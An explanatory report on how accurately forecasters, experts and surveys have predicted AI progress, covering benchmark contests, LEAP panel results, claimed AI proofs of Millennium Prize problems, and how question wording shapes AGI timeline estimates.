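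## Whether forecasters have underestimated AI progress

Old forecasts are a more direct test of whether people expect too little of AI. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI's test scores, revenue and economic effects by a fixed date, then compared the answers with what happened. Forecasters' predictions have usually been too low for difficult tests and revenue. They have been more accurate for employment and economic output, where most forecasters expected little change by now.

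### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. They had not expected a score that high until 2025, a forecast Steinhardt had already found surprisingly bold.

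Bad timing made the error somewhat larger, because the record score came out on the last day the forecasts covered. The contest's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and it was also too low. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50 percent by 2026.

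Results on the other three benchmarks were closer to the forecasts. AI scored about 68 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, against a predicted 57 percent. It did somewhat better than expected at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to cause errors.

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters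 get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters (percent) | Experts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| **Average** | **9.7** | **24.6** |

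The four outcomes were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because language models became much better at reasoning, which raised scores on several of these tests at once. Treating the outcomes as independent therefore exaggerates the forecasters' error. On that assumption, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply about 1 in 500.

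Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to specialists' general optimism about their own field.

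Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that move slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

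### Forecasts for 2025

People who already expected rapid progress did better at predicting AI test scores. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mainly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. HLMI here means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports their results.

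| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
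| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent and the SWE-bench record to 72 percent. Respondents who answered after the announcement therefore had a much easier task than the starting values suggest.

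Respondents underestimated revenue the most, in relative terms. The survey gave them an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. From the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion, that would have produced at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents did not underestimate everything, since they predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology.

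### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute repeats some questions to see whether the same people change their minds.

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

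A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this result came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore did much better than any one of them, but solved only two more problems than the four combined. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two correct solutions. The forecast was too low, but the percentages make the size of the error look much more precise than it is.

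LEAP's forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The best-known estimates come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. When LEAP opened a survey on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The horizon had roughly reached the level forecast for the end of the year almost eight months early.

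In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. His conclusion supports his side of that dispute, but he also lists his own errors.

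His largest numerical miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still seemed on track in October.

For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33 percent. If the set still had 15 problems, those scores differ by only three problems. Both are well above the experts' forecast for 2026, and above Todd's own forecast of 23 percent.

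Forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

### Mathematics and the Navier-Stokes claim

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI had solved one of them.

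The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Millennium Prize problem about them is to determine whether an idealized fluid that starts flowing smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model produced the proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In the proof, an outside force stirs the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

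OpenAI published two versions of the proof, a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical English and one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from the paper, which one of them said was not written for humans.

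Four weeks after OpenAI published the two versions, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the versions do not match. An AI that turns a written argument into Lean can repair or replace the argument. To demonstrate this, they gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the statement even though the written proof was wrong.

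They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one step, the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker, since it needs *m* + 5, and it uses a different argument. Elsewhere the two versions bound the same quantity by expressions that are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check does not show the paper is right, though they do not claim it is wrong.

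This matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper, but less to someone scoring a forecast, since a valid Lean proof of the right statement would be enough. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

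By early December 2026, the claim had been neither refuted nor formally accepted. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, still refers to "claims" that someone has settled the problem. The institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. According to *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the BBC reported that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

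On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day the organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. No person had yet read all of it. This later proof makes the 2054 estimate look too late even if OpenAI's proof turns out to have a flaw.

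OpenAI's result is the better test of what AI can do without a mathematician's help, but experts trust it less. The Riemann proof has stronger confirmation, but a person and an AI produced it together, so it would not count as a success for AI alone. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, also claimed a Navier-Stokes blowup with no outside force. They had not yet released a data file that others need to check it. OpenAI says its model has proved part of a third Millennium problem, Yang-Mills. Because it has not published the proof, outsiders cannot check the claim, and it should not count for or against any forecaster.

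Forecasters closer to the event also missed it. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of a comparable breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to expect it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

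A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so respondents could have considered 2026 possible. Many of them may also have known little about fluid equations. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone in his field agreed Navier-Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. AI researchers who didn't know this would have guessed too late even if they had judged AI correctly.

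### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast on the other side. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, compares the predictions for 2025 with events. It estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so progress expected in 12 months took about 18.

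In the scenario, SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. A leading AI company also reached a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 in the scenario, while OpenAI didn't reach that level until October. AI sped up AI research less than the scenario implied. But revenue was higher than in the scenario, with OpenAI's annualized revenue reaching about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

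The overall figure depends on the method. Averaging by type of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while taking every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84. For time horizons, the pace was 104 percent when compared with the authors' underlying model and 66 percent when compared with an erroneous graph they had published. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75 percent, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90. The authors graded themselves, but they published their calculations, and most of the errors they report count against them.

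The scenario was too fast, yet Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by more than the scenario overestimated it. He also notes that the scenario described the outcome its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

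Todd similarly thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That rule would have failed badly for Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million self-driving cars within a year, so it may suit software better than machines on public roads. The economist Tyler Cowen said in an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that two or three people with AI would be running billion-dollar companies in about two and a half years. Altman thought it could happen sooner, and his prediction is still open. LEAP asked about a harder version, in which at least three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 50 percent by the end of 2032.

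### Jobs and economic output

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they have been right. The forecast was correct but easy to make, because national employment and output usually change slowly. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have made it. A forecaster could also have made it either because she expected AI to remain weak or because she expected firms to be slow to adopt a powerful technology.

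Narrower figures may move sooner. At the top 15 technology companies, 15 percent of new hires in 2019 and 2023 had no more than a year of experience. That share had fallen to 7 percent by the time LEAP asked about it in late 2025, and the median expert expected it to stay close to that through 2040. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so an accurate forecast would not show that the forecaster understood AI's effect on jobs.

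Customers have spent far more on AI than even bullish forecasters expected. This suggests that they find the systems useful, or expect to, which complicates the claim that AI is impressive but not very useful. But a company can pay for AI tools without producing more, and spending on AI is small compared with the whole economy, so forecasters can greatly underestimate AI revenue and still be right about GDP.

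### Why forecasts of test scores were too low

Todd says he made mistakes because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the earlier one, but the faster trend continued.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show a similar expectation. The median expert thought the 80 percent horizon would more than double between April and the end of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, so growing another 2.4 times or so would take up to four years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts do, but here they expected eight hours by 2028, two years earlier.

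Todd's other mistake was to treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain. He now thinks a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. This works well for low scores, but a score can't exceed 100 percent. One way to allow for that limit is to double the *odds* of a correct answer (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) instead of the score. The table starts at 2 percent and projects the same early gain forward in three ways.

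| Equal periods of progress | Add 2 points each time | Double the score | Double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 40 |
| 6 | 14 | Impossible | 57 |
| 8 | 18 | Impossible | 84 |

All three forecasts start at almost the same place, so early data can't distinguish them, but after five periods they range from 12 to 64 percent. The odds column also shows why forecasters can overestimate progress near the top of the scale, where the same improvement in odds adds fewer percentage points. Some people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified argued that scores near 72 percent were on the steep part of the curve and would soon reach the maximum. Going from 72 to 88 percent would have required a system to almost triple its odds of success, while reaching the actual score of 81 percent required less than doubling them.

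Some forecasters seem to have judged a test by how hard it is for people. Epoch AI found that some respondents based their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on its difficulty instead of extrapolating from its past scores. This fits Mitchell's warning against assuming that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines. But other respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, a reason unrelated to human ability.

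The choice of questions also affects forecasters' record. Forecasting contests need outcomes that a judge can look up, such as benchmark scores. Developers can train a model on tasks of this kind by rewarding it when a program confirms its answer, so the abilities that are easiest to ask about are often those that improve fastest. RE-Bench, for instance, gives quick feedback on separate, tidy research problems, whereas real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once. Researchers also tend to introduce tests on which current systems score close to zero, where a surprise can only be upward. Questions about keeping a client's trust or running a small office might have produced a very different record, but few people have asked them because they are hard to score.

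### What these forecasts imply about AGI

None of these contests has yet scored a forecast of AGI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters had given similarly low probabilities to results on mathematics tests that did occur, which is a reason to doubt their 1 percent. But we can't work out the right figure from those errors, because AGI requires abilities that the tests did not measure.

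So far, accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores hasn't shown whose views of AGI to trust. In the survey for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that respondents' good benchmark forecasts would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030, their median date. But people with later dates made equally good forecasts, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. The two camps can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about what else a machine needs. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy likewise had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks.

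Forecasters have begun to expect more. LEAP respondents rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. In 2022, superforecasters had underestimated results on AI tests the most, and they also made the largest revision in LEAP. The median expert on the panel still expected AGI, by a demanding definition, around 2050.

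## How question wording and familiar examples shape expectations

A forecast of AGI depends partly on the wording of the question, as well as on the forecaster's view of AI. In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at everything by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations. Most people are never surveyed this way and instead see an AI do a few things and guess what else it can do. Researchers have measured how people make these guesses in experiments.

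### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. It described general human-level performance in two ways:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
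- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** exists when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

These definitions nearly imply each other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any job. An accountant's tasks, for example, include reconciling accounts and explaining a tax bill to a client. Deciding what to do next is also a task. If anything, FAOL should come slightly sooner, because it covers only the tasks that belong to some occupation.

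Researchers' answers showed the opposite pattern in every survey. The fourth survey's report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The table's figures for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by | Gap in years |
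|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The pattern goes back to the first survey, in 2016. Respondents expected HLMI in about 45 years, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for FAOL.

The method of combining answers may widen the gap. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so a minority who expect FAOL to take centuries can make the combined date much later. For example, if 40 percent of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance this century, the overall average could not reach 50 percent until the average among the other respondents reached about 83 percent. This would help explain the size of the gap, but not why respondents gave later dates when asked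 about occupations.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it. They suggest several explanations, and other survey results help to test some of them.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so researchers who expect a war or a collapse might give a later date for FAOL. However, the gap already appears in near-term forecasts, where respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. If they would have put the chance of HLMI by 2037 at 30 percent, the risk of disruption could account for the lower FAOL figure only if they saw a two-in-three chance of it stopping AI research within 14 years, and few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

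Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. This explanation doesn't fit well with the occupations they named as among the last that machines would take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does include a lot of manual work, came third with 56. Respondents also gave even odds that a machine could install the wiring in a new home within 17 years, far short of the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

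The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation that would be among the last. They therefore already had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. No such exercise preceded the HLMI question. But respondents who thought about individual tasks still gave fairly early dates. They expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem to take the longest of the survey's 39 tasks, at 27 years. Any effect of the exercise must therefore come from thinking about whole jobs, or about the hardest job, and not just from thinking about something specific.

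Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined surgeons losing their jobs, which would also require new laws and patients who trust machines. Grace and colleagues think this is possible, based on their experience testing the questions. They could check both explanations by dropping the list of occupations for a random half of respondents and by asking some people about tasks and occupations together, since someone who has just answered 2047 for every task would probably hesitate to answer 2116 for every job.

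*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools the answers to both questions with equal weight instead of choosing between them. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which wording is better, and it is fairer than quoting only the date that suits an argument. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, so it doesn't show what a typical researcher believes.

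### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also asked every question about dates in two forms. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied the years. One might answer that HLMI had a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years, 50 percent within twenty and 90 percent within sixty. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities.

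Respondents asked to supply years gave HLMI even odds within 17 years, while those asked to supply probabilities gave it even odds within 34. The survey split respondents at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which many people took as a sign that AI researchers had changed their minds about AI. The researchers probably had, since even the 34-year answer was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

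One possible reason is that many people have no exact date in mind. A researcher who thinks HLMI is a few decades off may write "20 years" when asked how long until there is a 50 percent chance of it. If asked instead for the chance within 20 years, she may feel that 30 percent sounds suitably cautious. Both answers are reasonable, but they contradict each other. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

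A survey that uses only one form of the question will therefore tend to get earlier or later dates for that reason alone. Müller and Bostrom's older survey of experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked for the years at which HLMI would reach probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, the form that produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys. Its definition of HLMI was also less demanding, requiring only that machines match a typical human in most professions. The form of the question doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, however, because AI Impacts asked about each in both forms.

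Wording does not always matter this much. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, four versions of a question about human extinction or a similar outcome got median answers of 5 percent in three cases and 10 percent in the other in 2023. The similarity may mean that researchers had a settled opinion, but 5 percent is also a natural answer for anyone who thinks something is unlikely and doesn't want to rule it out.

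### Who answered the fourth survey

Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 18 years earlier. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. According to Portfolio, 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

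AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because it draws its sample from conferences and journals where those companies now publish less. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those of the field as a whole. The answers also date from the end of 2024, about 21 months before AI Impacts published them, so respondents had not yet seen an AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad or claim a Millennium Prize problem.

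### The definition behind LEAP's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute instead used numerical thresholds to define AGI in the spring 2026 survey of its expert panel, LEAP. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

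The institute asked panelists whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance, with 2050 as the median year. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the two answers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, not 50 percent.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
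|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, experts would reach even odds roughly in the late 2050s, though the medians for the two questions may come from different people. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes the threshold in a footnote as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

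LEAP's definition is in most respects easier to meet than HLMI's, although it sounds demanding. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets the machine cost more than a person. LEAP's experts still gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had given for HLMI more than a year earlier, so the difficulty of the definition can't explain the difference. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI, and its panelists had to guess when their colleagues would agree.

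A looser definition of AGI can lead to very different answers. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said AGI already existed and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. Nearly half of these researchers thus expected to have AGI by 2028, while LEAP's median expert gave it a 20 percent chance by 2039. The poll was small and the two groups differ, so the definition may explain only part of the difference in their answers.

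Forecasts that don't define AGI are even harder to interpret. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI says he is "70 to 80% there" on AGI, he could mean something close to the Cybernews definition, in which case many researchers would agree with him, or something close to LEAP's, in which case few would. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also reports that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so many panelists would not be very surprised if the leaders turned out to be right.

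### LEAP's three scenarios

Asking people to choose between detailed descriptions causes other problems. In 2025, LEAP presented a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but has no transformative impact. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

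*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the survey had no "none of these" option, so someone who expects AI to stagnate must choose a scenario in which it still improves. The question asks which scenario is the closest match, so a pessimist can choose the slow one without endorsing every detail. The worry is still reasonable, because people may infer from the list that stagnation is not a serious possibility. To find out whether the omission changed anyone's answer, the institute would have to offer a fourth scenario to a random group of panelists and compare the results.

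The same critic also objected, correctly, that the institute had misreported what its survey measured. The institute had written that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually call the rapid scenario the best match. Suppose one panelist is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23 percent, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid.

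The institute accepted this and reworded both its report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The numbers didn't change, but they no longer support a claim about how likely rapid progress is.

### What people expect of an AI teammate

Portfolio reports that members of the public who take part in LEAP predicted less AI progress than experts did in 71 percent of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. But ordinary people often expect too much of a particular AI system when researchers ask them about it.

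Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), using 203 American online workers in January 2023. Each participant answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an "AI system". Kelly and colleagues chose AI models that scored about as well as the human teammates on each topic, so the AI's actual performance gave participants no reason to rate it higher.

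A third of the participants never learned any scores. On average, they guessed that a human teammate had got 0.8 more questions right than they had, and that an AI had got 3.0 more. The remaining participants saw the true scores after every set. They corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, those with a high-scoring teammate still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally good human.

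Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They used it to estimate the ability that participants *thought* their teammate had in each topic. Participants expected less variation between topics from an AI than from a person. They accepted that a human teammate might know a lot about video games and little about art, but expected the AI to be good at everything.

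This result shows how people imagine AI, but not how uneven the AI's abilities were. The researchers selected separate models for each topic to match human scores, so the "AI system" was not a single system with its own strengths and weaknesses.

### How one answer changes people's expectations

Human generalization is the step from seeing an AI succeed or fail at one task to expecting it to succeed or fail at another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They measured generalization as the difference between the two estimates.

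The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, the knowledge test MMLU and a set of harder reasoning problems. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. Someone who learns that a model can do college physics may expect it to do simple mathematics, but will conclude nothing about Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. They could predict people's revisions from the text of the questions, so participants were not guessing at random.

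They then worked out what this means for someone deciding when to use a model. In one of their examples, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user has 100 questions of each of these three types. With A, she soon notices that it is good only at arithmetic, so she asks it just the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Because B succeeds at multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all mathematics, so she asks it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

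B is more useful if mistakes do no harm. But if each wrong answer does as much harm as two right answers do good, B's mistakes cancel out its benefits, and the user would be better off with A. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their findings to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did a lot of harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident after a short interaction.

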